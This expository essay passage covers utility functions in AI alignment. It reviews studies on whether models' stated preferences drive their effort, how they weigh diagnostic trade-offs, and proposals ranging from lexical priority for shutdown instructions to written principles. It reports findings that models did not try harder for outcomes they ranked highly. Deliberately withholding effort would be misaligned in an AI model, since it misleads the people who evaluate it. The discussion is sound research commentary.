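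Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of new choices by seven models. They then told the models that if their piece of writing, such as an essay or translation, won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. In a separate test, every prompt offered the same outcome, but only one prompt in each pair urged the model to try hard. Judges preferred the work that followed the urging 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better. If a person said that saving lives mattered enormously to them but worked no harder to save any, we would doubt the ranking. Still, a model may already do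 its best by default, or may not believe the sponsor is real.

Measuring what a model values is also different from giving it a goal. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used models' medical diagnoses to infer how much more heavily the models weighed a missed illness than a false alarm. The models' decisions were largely but not perfectly consistent. But the models described their own trade-offs inaccurately and had difficulty adopting a different one specified in the prompt. Writing down the right utility function would therefore not be enough to make these models follow it.

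Models are no more reliable when they judge what someone else prefers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel. If a model estimates that the person would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, it should also predict that they would be indifferent between the two when the first costs $100 more. The answers to these two kinds of question persistently disagreed, and no single utility function fitted both. People are similarly inconsistent when they choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

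### Goals without a single number

A system could keep a set of utility functions, as Ruth did for law and music, and act only on the preferences they share. This can still fit Harsanyi's approach. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) shows that for a finite group, a sum like his exists even if people's rankings have gaps and we can't compare one person's gains with another's. The totals are then arrays of numbers, and two options may remain unranked.

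Participants in the discussion of utility functions suggested looking for changes that leave nearly everyone better off, with compensation for those who lose. One also wanted to require that everyone affected understand and endorse the change, but conceded that this is unworkable for large groups because almost everything has side effects on somebody. A person with inconsistent preferences may also count as worse off after any change.

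Another option is to put some goals strictly before others. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recommends this for shutdown instructions, so that no amount of success at a task could justify disobeying one. Such a system violates continuity, as Ruth did when friendship always came first, and it has the same problem with small chances. Unless its designers limit this priority, it should give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion.

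*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It proposes that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, and that the system follow them. We already expect doctors to follow standards of this kind, such as keeping a patient's secrets without first estimating how much others would benefit from disclosure. People who disagree about what matters most in life can often agree on such rules.

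OpenAI relies partly on written principles in its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Under the October 2026 version, models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest, protect human agency and show care. They must stay within some firm boundaries and otherwise use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. This approach doesn't require anyone to specify how much honesty is worth relative to care, but it also means that nobody can calculate in advance what a model will do when the two conflict. If Chawla and colleagues are right, the same model might resolve that conflict differently in two conversations.

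### When limits and discount rates are unknown

The proposals differ in how much they require people to have settled:

| Proposal | Complete utility function | Limit on utility | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's sum | Needed for each person | Not needed for prospects with finitely many outcomes | Must already be in people's utilities |
| Worst at 0, best at 1 | Needed for each person | Needed | As above, but no discount for being born later |
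| Extrapolated volition | Left to reflection | Left to reflection | Left to reflection |
| Reward model | Fitted whether or not people have one | Not needed | Absorbed from the people who compare answers |
| Set of functions | Not needed | Can include several views | Can include several rates |
| Written principles | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

In Harsanyi's sum, a mistake about one person's limit can affect everybody. If Ann's utility has no upper limit and everyone else's does, a tiny chance of a large enough gain for Ann outweighs any loss to all the others. Scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1 prevents this, but it can't include Ann until someone decides where her utility levels off. This scaling also treats everyone alike, so it can't give someone less weight for being born in 2200. If the generations never end, the sum may be infinite.

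A reward model's output doesn't show that these questions are open. When people compare two answers about climate policy, their choices reflect their impatience, their doubts about forecasts and their views on future generations, and the model combines all of these into one score. It will also score answers about trillion-year lives, even if nobody who supplied the comparisons has ever thought about one.

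A set of utility functions keeps the disagreement visible. Suppose a project produces one unit of welfare every year forever, and the set includes discount rates of 0.1% and 1.5%. The benefits are worth about 1,000 units at the first rate and 67 at the second. If the project requires giving up 50 units now, it is worthwhile at both rates and the system can go ahead. If it requires giving up 500, it is worthwhile only at the first rate and the system has no preference. Similarly, including a bounded function can prevent the system from choosing a reckless gamble that has higher expected utility under an unbounded one. The more views the set includes, the more often the system has no preference and needs another rule to decide what to do.

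People who apply written principles have to decide such cases themselves. The engineers sealing the waste store couldn't work out from a principle of care for future people whether to prevent one death in 100 years or 100 deaths in 500 years. They could decide without choosing a discount rate, and most people would probably trust their decision more that way. But if they had to make thousands of similar decisions, they would want to treat similar cases the same way, and would soon need to say how much a century's delay should count.
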